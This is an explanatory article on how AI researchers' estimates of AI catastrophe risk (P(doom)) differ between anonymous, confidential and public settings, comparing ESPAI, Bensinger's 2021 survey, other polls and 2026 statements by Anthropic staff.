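# Anonymous and Public Estimates of AI Catastrophe Risk, and the Effect of Social Pressure on Them

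## What is being compared: beliefs, reports and who can see them

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online rationalist circles and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several prominent scientists began warning about AI. Definitions and time frames vary between speakers. Researchers, executives and commentators give their figures publicly in interviews, podcasts and posts. Survey teams also collect figures from AI researchers and publish them without names. The public figures range from practically zero to above 99%, while the median answer in the best-known survey is 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Social pressure is one possible reason for the difference, since people may adjust their number according to who will hear it.

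Suppose a machine learning researcher believes that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 15%. She enters 15% in an anonymous web form. At a meeting with colleagues, several of whom regard the topic as science fiction, she says 5%. In a television interview she says 25%, because she wants viewers to take the danger seriously and suspects that 15% would not worry them. Her belief is the same each time. The *audience effect* is the change in a person's reported probability caused by who will see it. Relative to her anonymous answer, hers is minus 10 percentage points among colleagues and plus 10 on television.

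Nobody else sees all the estimates she gave that week. The public sees the figure she gave on television and, some months later, perhaps an average from a survey that other people filled in.

### Who can link an answer to a person

An answer is *anonymous* when nobody, including the survey team, can link it to a person. It is *confidential* when the survey team can make the link but promises not to reveal it. A *pseudonymous* answer appears under an alias, as on forecasting websites where users compete under screen names. The site's operator may know who uses the alias, and the alias can gain a reputation that its owner wants to protect. An answer is *attributed* when the person says or publishes it under their own name.

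Researchers often confuse anonymity with confidentiality. Western Washington University's *Anonymity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* says that researchers who promise anonymity frequently mean only that they will remove names or report totals, and that they should promise that instead. Under the rules in Brandeis University's *Anonymous vs. Confidential*, a study that replaces names with codes but keeps a master list is confidential rather than anonymous, however securely the investigator stores the list. Saint Mary's University of Minnesota's *Best practices for anonymous survey research* (2025) says that a form requiring an email login tells the researcher who took part, even if no address is attached to any answer. Anonymity is fairly uncommon in research on people, according to Evergreen State College's *Understanding Confidentiality and Anonymity*, because most of this research requires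 signed consent.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest AI survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and has conducted it four times among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that for the 2023 edition, the team told recipients that the results would be anonymized, emailed each of them a private link and offered a $50 reward. The team later drew random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and looked up their gender, region, citations and employer type in public data. This was possible only because the team knew who had responded. It also checked whether such characteristics were associated with respondents' answers, which seems to require linking each person to their answers. The team kept its promise, since it anonymized what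 it released. But the survey was confidential rather than anonymous, and a few researchers may have been able to see who gave which estimate, even though they kept the names private.

A survey can also fail to be anonymous even if it collects no names. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts with a consent form stating that he collected no personal information. But the survey recorded career and years of experience, and most of the AI safety researchers in his sample (at most about ten people) came from a Cambridge fellowship in which he took part. Clark University's *anonymous vs confidential* sets a strict test, under which data are not anonymous if there is even a reasonable probability that someone could guess who a subject is. The data on most of Field's academics probably pass this test, but it is less clear whether the data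 on the few safety researchers do.

### Which way the pressure runs

*Social desirability bias* is the gap between what people believe and what they report that comes from wanting others to think well of them. It is narrower than the audience effect, which also covers other motives. For example, an executive may report a lower estimate on a lawyer's advice, and a campaigner may report a higher one to influence a vote, even if neither cares much about being liked.

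Survey researchers know this bias best from topics where nearly everyone agrees which answer is respectable. People under-report drug use, for example, so if more of them admit to it in private than to an interviewer, an analyst can be fairly confident that the private answers are closer to the truth and that the interview answers understate drug use. There is no such agreement about AI risk. Depending on the audience, a high estimate can look alarmist or responsible, and a low one can look sober or complacent. Field notes that online debate has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" both used as insults, so people can be penalized for estimates at either end of the scale.

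AI researchers' views could create social pressure in either direction. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding the research, about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Someone who expects colleagues to think this has a reason to keep a high estimate quiet. Yet 70% of the respondents who answered a question on safety research wanted society to give it more priority, and 77% of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Among people with these views, an estimate of zero could look careless. Some commentators go further and treat P(doom) mainly as a way of showing that one belongs to the people who have seriously considered the danger.

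People can feel pressure to give higher risk estimates even when they answer anonymously. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience answered by QR code, and the poll collected no identifying information. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the mean estimate rose by about six percentage points. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise as a change of belief, but they concede that attendees may have felt social pressure to report more risk and that anonymous polling only partly relieves it. Their design cannot distinguish a change of belief from a response to that pressure.

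Anonymity also cannot remove conformity that has changed what people believe. Psychologists distinguish impression management, which people direct at others, from self-deception, in which they sincerely hold the flattering view. If a researcher has come to believe 5% because everyone around her believes 5%, she will give that answer both publicly and anonymously, so her audience effect is zero even though social pressure has shaped her estimate.

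### Why the outcome will not settle it

Investigators can sometimes check a person's report of drug use against a test, but no such check exists for a reported probability of catastrophe. Later events will not provide one either, because nobody will be left to check the forecasts if AI causes human extinction, and survival is consistent with an honest estimate of either 1% or 40%. Some versions of the question also have no end date.

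Even if these forecasts had a resolution date, waiting for the outcome would not show whether people had reported what they believed. Forecasters commonly grade a prediction with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. Suppose two people both believe the chance of catastrophe this century is 30%, but one reports 30% and the other reports 5% to avoid ridicule. If the century ends without catastrophe, the honest forecaster scores 0.30² = 0.09 and the dishonest one scores 0.05² = 0.0025. The dishonest forecaster does better because the score measures how close a report is to the outcome, not how close it is to the forecaster's belief.

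An honest report may also be a poor forecast. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI with, as far as they know, no unusual skill at forecasting. The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better than humans put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years in effect put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was asked. These differences need not mean that people were hiding their beliefs, since some may have had no settled estimate.

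In *FAQ*, a 2025 post on the survey's methods, Grace treats the answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She also discusses the concern that respondents who seldom think in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller, in which case their answers would differ from their beliefs even in private. But she still wants honest guesses, because people commonly assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and sincere answers can refute that assumption even if they are inaccurate. For this purpose, whether respondents shade their answers matters more than how well they forecast.

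### Splitting the gap between public and anonymous figures

Since the future will not sort honest reports from shaded ones, the comparison between public and anonymous figures has to carry the weight, and that comparison mixes several things. Public speakers and survey respondents are mostly different people, who answered different questions on different dates. It helps to imagine the speakers answering twice more, both times anonymously. That gives four averages:

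- P: what the speakers say in public.
- Q: what the same speakers would answer anonymously to the same question on the same day.
- R: what they would answer anonymously to the survey's question on the survey's date.
- S: what the survey's respondents answer anonymously.

The gap that everybody can see is P − S, and it splits as follows:

P − S = (P − Q) + (R − S) + (Q − R)

P − Q is the audience effect, averaged over the speakers. Q − R is the effect of wording and date. R − S is a *selection effect*, the difference in anonymous answers that arises because the speakers and respondents are different people. The equation holds for any numbers because Q and R cancel out, but it is hard to apply because Q and R are normally unknown and only P and S are public.

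Two invented cases, in percentage points, show how little the visible gap gives away.

| | Large gap, no audience effect | No gap, hidden audience effect |
|---|---|---|
| P: speakers, in public | 30 | 6 |
| Q: speakers, anonymous, same question | 30 | 18 |
| R: speakers, anonymous, survey's question | 22 | 18 |
| S: respondents, anonymous | 6 | 6 |
| Audience effect (P − Q) | 0 | −12 |
| Selection effect (R − S) | 16 | 12 |
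| Wording and date (Q − R) | 8 | 0 |
| **Visible gap (P − S)** | **24** | **0** |

In the case with the large gap, four speakers give public estimates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, an average of 30%. Five survey respondents anonymously give 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 10%, an average of 6%. All four speakers would have given the same answers anonymously to the same questions, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that AI researchers say 30% in public and admit to 6% in private. Eight points of the 24-point gap arise because the interviewers asked what happens if companies carry on without regulation. The survey's question sets no such condition, and the speakers would answer it with 5%, 15%, 30% and 38%, an average of 22%. The other 16 points arise because worried people accepted the interviews.

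In the case with no gap, the respondents are the same, but the speakers say 2, 5, 7 and 10, so the two groups' averages are equal. These speakers would have typed 10, 15, 20 and 27 anonymously. Each of them cut their figure by more than half in public, and the average cut happens to equal the amount by which the speakers are, on average, more worried than the respondents.

An average can hide shading in a third way, when speakers shade in opposite directions. Suppose four speakers all believe 20%, but two say 30% to a worried audience and two say 10% at an industry event. P and Q are then both 20%, and the average audience effect is zero, although nobody reported their belief. This matters more for AI risk than for drug use, because social pressure can push AI risk estimates either up or down.

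Social pressure can also affect quantities other than P − Q. A researcher who would be embarrassed to say 40 on television may turn down the invitation, and the pressure then affects R − S by changing who speaks. If the survey is confidential, respondents may adjust their answers to suit the survey team, so that S is no longer a baseline free of social pressure. Selection can affect surveys too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as one limitation of expert surveys that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential (which is not quite the same as thinking it safe).

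Splitting the gap into averages of individual changes also requires means on both sides, but surveys tend to report the median as their main result. On the main extinction question in the 2023 ESPAI, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Comparing a mean of public statements with that median therefore adds about 11 points to the gap, even if no speaker has adjusted their estimate for the public.

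Two real surveys suggest how large the other terms can be. Before the Harvard talk began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about 34 points above the ESPAI mean, and neither group was speaking publicly under its own name. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference to who chose to attend, the different populations, the use of answer bins instead of free numerical answers, more than two years of AI progress, and a clause they had added asking people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They do not estimate how much each contributed. Some social pressure may have been present in the hall even then, but a gap this large can clearly arise without public statements.

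Measuring P − Q directly would require a public and an anonymous answer from the same person to the same question at about the same time. Part of this material exists for Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner. He gave a P(doom) figure in public in July 2023, and he is on the list of participants who let Grace and colleagues thank them by name for taking the survey that October. His survey answers are confidential.

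## What AI risk surveys promised respondents and what they found

Bengio was one of the 2,778 researchers who answered ESPAI in October 2023. The survey's results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), links to a full dataset of anonymized responses, so his answers are probably there without his name. Other groups have since answered similar questions under different privacy terms, and the median estimates range from 5% to about 50%. But the surveys also asked different people different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of that range, if any, comes from the privacy terms.

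### What the surveys promised

In 2023, Grace and colleagues promised anonymized results but could see who had responded. A payment company issued the $50 reward, which created another record of who took part. The reward options, which could include a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation, depended on the respondent's country, inferred from their IP address.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the results without mentioning privacy terms. The terms were probably the same as in 2023, since Grace describes the editions as very similar. She also writes that she usually recognizes a very small fraction of the names, and that friends mention having taken the survey. In 2024, four people mentioned her by first name in their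 written comments. Such respondents may have pictured her reading their answers, and a promise not to publish their names would not prevent that.

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety. Its organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who consented to public sharing. The write-up doesn't name respondents, but it quotes some of their comments, so a colleague might recognize someone's argument. It is unclear whether the organizers could link answers to people. Asking for consent could also have affected the results by changing whose estimates appeared or, if attendees had to decide before answering, by leading them to adjust their estimates for outside readers.

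The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A panel that follows the same experts over time normally needs to link answers to individuals, so LEAP is probably confidential at best, rather than anonymous. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* groups the forecasters' reasons by position. For example, those who expected early government restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, while those who expected late ones argued that governments usually regulate deployment and use.

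The table below also includes Field's survey and the Harvard poll, neither of which collected names. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about their concerns.

| Survey | Who answered | Privacy | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, general version | 1,321 AI authors | Confidential | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
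| ESPAI 2023, control version | 661 AI authors | Confidential | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| ESPAI 2023, 100-year version | 655 AI authors | Confidential | AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| ESPAI 2023, overall impact | 2,704 AI authors | Confidential | Long-run impact of human-level AI is extremely bad | Median 5%, mean 9% |
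| ESPAI 2024, general version | A random share of 1,580 AI authors | Probably confidential | Same as the general version in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Harvard poll, before the talk | Audience at a talk on AI extinction risk | Anonymous | General ESPAI version, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 attendees | Published without names, by consent | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
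| LEAP, 2026 | Expert panel | Probably confidential | Two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | No personal information collected | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Unclear | Main concern about AI, in the respondent's own words | About 3% named existential risk |

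### How far wording alone moves the answer

The four ESPAI 2023 rows share a population, a month and a set of privacy terms, so they give an idea of how wording alone can affect answers. Grace and colleagues showed each respondent only one of the general, control and 100-year versions, chosen at random.

Losing control of advanced AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so respondents should have given the control version a probability no higher than the general version. Instead, the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher for the control version. That difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A few words also raised the median from 5% to 10% among people who had received the same promise. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

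The question on overall impact had a larger effect on the mean. Respondents were to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to the extremely bad category, which had human extinction as its example. Every respondent who reached the end also received one of the three versions above, whose means were between 14.4% and 19.4%. So largely the same people gave answers that suggest rather different levels of worry, in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. Dividing a fixed total among five categories may have lowered the figure, although the assumption that such machines will exist should, if anything, have raised it.

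Respondents could also interpret the outcome in different ways. Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability in the three versions belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. The Summit survey had the same problem. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the attendee thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive. Two people with the same expectations could therefore report different numbers even if both answered honestly.

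### Why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024

The ESPAI median on the general version rose from 5% to 10% between October 2023 and December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few answers change. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10% when the three versions are pooled. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%.

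According to Portfolio, 1,489 people answered the three versions of the question between them. Their mean estimate was 18.2%, and 26% of them gave at least 25%. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports the 1,489 answers, the median of 10% and the mean of 18% as if they all came from one question. The pooled mean for 2023, weighted by the number of answers to each version, was about 16.6%, so the mean rose by about 1.6 points on the pooled answers and about 2.1 points on the general version.

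In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for authors at the same six venues as before. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023, so a small change in who answered might account for some of the rise.

In the earlier editions of ESPAI, average estimates of AI risk did not rise much between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, even though public discussion of AI extinction became far more common and many scientists signed two widely publicized letters about AI safety. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general version and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the control version, while the average probability of an extremely bad impact fell from 14% to 9%. This is a rough check on the idea that respondents had been hiding high estimates because the subject was embarrassing, since one might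 then expect their answers to rise as it became more respectable.

This is weak evidence that respondents were not hiding much. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. Respondents may also have become more candid as their private estimates fell. Grace and colleagues recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

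### Who was asked

The ESPAI question closest to the Summit's is the 100-year version, which had a median of 5%, compared with the Summit's 25%. But the Summit question did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and its deadline of 2100 was nearer. AI also developed for more than two years between the two surveys.

Still, the main difference is probably who took part. People who attend a meeting on existential security have usually concluded that the danger is worth devoting a career to. The lowest estimate among the 59 was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median, and nine of them gave 70% or more. Critics objected that the guest list drew heavily on one intellectual circle, and an organizer accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. The attendees who withheld consent may also have differed from those who gave it, but outsiders can't check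 how.

Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 edition, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Employees of these companies are among those whose public estimates attract the most attention, but ESPAI is only an imperfect guide to what they might say in private.

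Seniority seems to matter less. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad impact, as did 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations, but only 48.0% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. If prominent researchers sound much more or less worried in public than ESPAI respondents do, their prominence as scientists probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

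### Results that are not probabilities of catastrophe

The LEAP result of about 25% is the probability that authoritarian government spreads if AI progress is rapid, so its similarity to the Summit median is a coincidence. If a panellist gave this answer and put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, that path would add only five percentage points to their overall probability of such a spread.

FRI at first misreported another LEAP figure as a probability. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. Respondents had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. FRI corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

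The correction matters for any study of social pressure because a forecast of what colleagues will say can differ from the forecaster's own view even if she has no wish to please them. An expert who privately expects rapid progress might still answer 10% because she thinks the other panellists are slow to recognize change. If she were asked for her own P(doom), the same belief about her colleagues might lead her to conform to their views.

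The figures from Field's survey and from O'Donovan and colleagues are percentages of respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe. Some of the 77% in Field's row may have a probability of 1% in mind and others 50%, because either can justify concern if the stakes are high enough.

Portfolio concludes that the University College London survey, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, does not refute the ESPAI figures. This seems right, partly because people can take extinction seriously while naming a different main concern. The 2024 ESPAI respondents gave a median 10% chance of extinction or something similar, but they were more widely worried about nearer problems. Portfolio reports that 83% considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

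An open question also requires respondents to bring up the subject themselves. A researcher who fears looking alarmist can leave extinction out of a written answer without saying anything false, but if she is asked for its probability, she has to give her estimate, misreport it or skip the question. ESPAI could have the opposite problem, since a direct question may suggest to people with no view that 0% is a careless answer. Neither survey tested these possibilities. Differences in recruitment may matter too. Grace, who runs the competing survey, puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues at 4% and says they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

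### Privacy never varied by itself

The anonymous poll by Kestin and Soares produced far higher probability estimates than the confidential ESPAI, but this doesn't show that full anonymity frees people to admit to more risk. The poll's respondents had come to a talk on AI extinction, and would probably have given high estimates on a signed form as well.

The conclusion that privacy makes no difference is no better supported, because the surveys differ enough in wording and recruitment to hide an audience effect of five or ten points.

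Random assignment could separate the effect of privacy from that of other factors, and the ESPAI team already used it for other purposes. In its 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen addresses and no payment to another 1,003, and found that payment substantially raised the response rate. It also randomized the wording of the extinction question in the same survey. If it had sent half of the invitations with an untraceable link and half with a personal one, the difference between the two groups' answers would have estimated the effect of being identifiable to the survey team, provided that similar people responded in both groups.

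## Do AI researchers shade their numbers in public? A 2021 test and later testimony

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely they thought a disaster was. He suspected that people in the field avoided stating high probabilities publicly. His survey seems to be the closest anyone has come to checking this, although he designed it to settle a slightly different argument.

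### The dispute behind the survey

The argument began on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger replied that this was far too low, and that it might be part of a wider pattern in which people start with a P(doom) of 25% or 70%, worry about looking like crackpots, and find a way to justify something between 1% and 10%. A number in that range, he argued, lets them sound moderate by saying that disaster is unlikely but would be terrible.

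Bensinger gave examples from public writing. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky had written that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10%", a lower bound with no upper bound. In 2017 the careers organization 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%. Bensinger thought most specialists' estimates were above that range. Drawing on private correspondence, he had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organizations would give a more than 10% chance that the future will permanently lose much of its value because researchers fail to solve some technical AI safety problem. The five were MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

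Carlsmith conceded that 5% might be too low, and said his own figure moved between 0.1% and 40% when he varied his assumptions. But the safety researchers he had consulted outside MIRI did not seem as worried as Bensinger claimed. He also warned that a writer can overstate a risk out of caution. Max Daniel, another participant, pointed out that people who think a catastrophe likely are more inclined to take up safety work, so safety researchers' estimates partly reflect who joins the field. Rohin Shah doubted the 80% prediction and offered to bet against it. He and Bensinger discussed the terms by email, and the survey followed.

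The bet was about what researchers believed, not about whether they shaded their numbers in public.

### What the 44 respondents answered

For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared the survey within OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Over 23 days, 44 people answered, about 38% of those invited. Bensinger removed names before publishing the spreadsheet of answers, so the survey was confidential rather than anonymous, at least for the people whose names he had.

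Both questions asked how likely the future is to turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. They differed in the cause:

- Question 1 blamed humanity for not doing enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- Question 2 blamed AI systems for not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

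The individual answers that Bensinger quotes for question 1 ranged from 1.9% to 98%. Many respondents added that their figures were unstable and might change if they thought for longer.

Bensinger tested his prediction on question 1, which was close to his 2017 claim. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five organizations as their employer (none named DeepMind), 11 (58%) gave more than 10%, well short of the 80% he had predicted. At least two of the other eight answered exactly 10%, and counting them would raise the share to 68%. Among technical safety researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) gave more than 10%. Bensinger accepted that the result cast doubt on his claim, though he thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017.

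*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) reports a very different figure from the same survey, with 91% of researchers giving double-digit probabilities. The 91% figure refers to question 2, counts answers of exactly 10%, and covers a different list of organizations that leaves out FHI. Both percentages may be correct, but they give rather different impressions of how worried the field was.

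### Comparing the answers with public estimates

In the comments on the results, a reader who kept a database of existential risk estimates ranked the survey about fourth highest of roughly 15. This surprised him, because many of the lower estimates came from people at the same organizations. Before seeing the results, six readers had also posted predictions of the median for question 1, and five of them guessed below the actual 20%. Both facts fit the idea that researchers in the field sounded calmer in public than they were.

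Bensinger offered several reasons why this might happen. Researchers might expect to sound like sober scientists if they give a low but worrying probability, and like doomsday prophets if they give a high one. Pessimists might fear starting a panic or encouraging companies and governments to race. They might not want the work of defending an unusual view against everyone who challenges it. And if the first few people to publish happened to be optimists, other optimists might find it easier to follow. Most of these are reasons for a pessimist to stay silent, which would produce a selection effect. Only some would also lead someone who does speak to lower the number, and Bensinger's first guess was that optimists had been more willing to publish.

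The database's keeper then objected that three earlier surveys had also withheld respondents' names, yet all three had produced lower figures than Bensinger's. If pessimists speak freely when their names are hidden, those surveys should have produced high figures too. Two of them are easy to dismiss, but the third is much harder. Of those two, one dated from a 2008 conference, and the other was an early edition of ESPAI, whose respondents were machine learning researchers rather than safety specialists.

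### A second survey of much the same field

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) about a week after Bensinger's results appeared. They had written to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 had replied. They mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe these researchers found most likely, and their published summary left out the overall probability of catastrophe. One of the three reported a median of 10% and a mean of 23% in the comments on Bensinger's post. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the same median and reports that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

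| | Bensinger, question 2 | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| Replies | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
| Cause of the loss | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | Any development, deployment or governance of AI, including misuse and war |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | About 40% | 23% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |

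Clarke and colleagues asked about a wider range of causes, so the same people should have given a higher number, but the median was 20 points lower. Neither survey published names, so public exposure cannot explain the difference. These two confidential surveys of overlapping groups, taken nine months apart, differed by about as much as Bensinger's survey differed from many of the public estimates. The gap between his survey and the public estimates could therefore have arisen without any shading.

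The commenters looked for other explanations. MIRI employees were more common in Bensinger's sample and far more worried than the other respondents, with a median of 70% on question 2. But when Bensinger excluded MIRI employees and the 17 people who had named no employer, the median among the remaining 22 was still 26%. Other differences in recruitment may matter more, since Bensinger's survey went to OpenAI and DeepMind, while the other survey went to a larger number of small groups, many of which did not focus mainly on advanced AI.

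Wording probably contributed too. Respondents had to decide how large a loss was "drastic". Bensinger would have counted the loss of 10% of the future's value, whereas other readers had in mind the loss of most of it. The threshold makes little difference to someone who expects an AI takeover to destroy nearly everything of value, but it could matter for milder scenarios. Clarke and colleagues also had respondents choose from a list of probabilities with many more low options than high ones.

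Bensinger noted in his write-up that respondents may also have raised their estimates to suit him, since they may have known he gave AI risk a high probability and some may have followed the forum dispute. If so, the survey may have overstated the private estimates it was meant to reveal. Nobody could test this with the data, and the database's keeper doubted that the effect could produce such a large difference.

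Another suggestion was that the less expert respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey had deferred to what they thought was the expert consensus. If experts had been understating their views in public, that apparent consensus would have been too low, and these respondents would have sincerely repeated it on a confidential form. Low confidential answers would then not count against the idea that experts understate their views in public, but this also makes the idea hard to test.

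In the discussion of Carlsmith's report, Ryan Carey put several public estimates and the 2008 survey at about 3%, and safety researchers at about 30%. He thought the gap was easy to explain, because low figures protect the credibility of a person or field, and people who choose safety work are unusually worried. Both points seem plausible, but his low group includes a survey that withheld names, so its respondents had less reason to protect themselves. His high group also leaves out the 10% median from Clarke and colleagues, which had not yet been published. Recruitment and wording seem the most likely causes of most of the difference between the two surveys, although nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

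### People who noticed the pressure

The best evidence of shading in this debate is one commenter's account of his own behaviour. After two conversations about AI timelines with people he expected to be put off by high probabilities, he noticed that he had given uncharacteristically low figures for transformative AI within ten years and similar questions. He had not done it on purpose. He thought estimates naturally vary from one occasion to the next, but that a consistent trend in one direction suggests a bias.

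The same person had answered the August 2020 survey. He recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that he expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%, but he gave his real figures anyway, believing that the survey was anonymized. He therefore reports lowering his estimates in conversation but not in the survey, as one would expect if people feel less social pressure when they think they are anonymous. But this is one person's memory, offered in support of a hypothesis he already favoured, and the conversations were about when AI would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

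Social pressure in this community can also push in the opposite direction. Another writer on the forum said he felt his social circle was pushing him to accept an argument that Carlsmith's step-by-step method is biased, when he would have preferred to give the method some weight.

### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to him privately.

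This is a direct allegation of an audience effect, but it contains no probabilities. An executive who puts the risk at 15% could give that figure to both a journalist and a colleague, but choose calmer words for the journalist. Private conversations at work also involve social pressure. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time" for humanity. Seeming relaxed may be awkward among people who talk like this. The contrast he describes could arise because people understate their concern to the press, overstate it to colleagues, or do some of each.

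Coxon had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. This matters because some people suspect the largest companies of advertising the danger to attract regulation that would hold back smaller competitors, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes. But Coxon was arguing for a slowdown and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models, and his case is stronger if insiders are secretly afraid. He may also have heard more from frightened colleagues than from calm ones. Bensinger also based his impression of private opinion on conversations and correspondence, and his survey found fewer researchers above 10% than he expected.

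Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put his own probability at more than 10% within the next decade. The longer text in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* adds that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about a future superintelligence. Hubinger confirmed the belief but did not say whether executives soften their language for journalists. His post shows that a senior employee can state such a figure under his own name and keep his job, at least at Anthropic. "More than 10%" is the kind of lower bound that Bensinger complained about in 2021, since it fits a belief of 12% or 60%.

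A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). If so, the people whose public statements get the most attention may have the most concern to hide. But some of them give high figures in public. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites an estimate of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If he softens his views for the press, his private figure must be higher, but nobody has published one.

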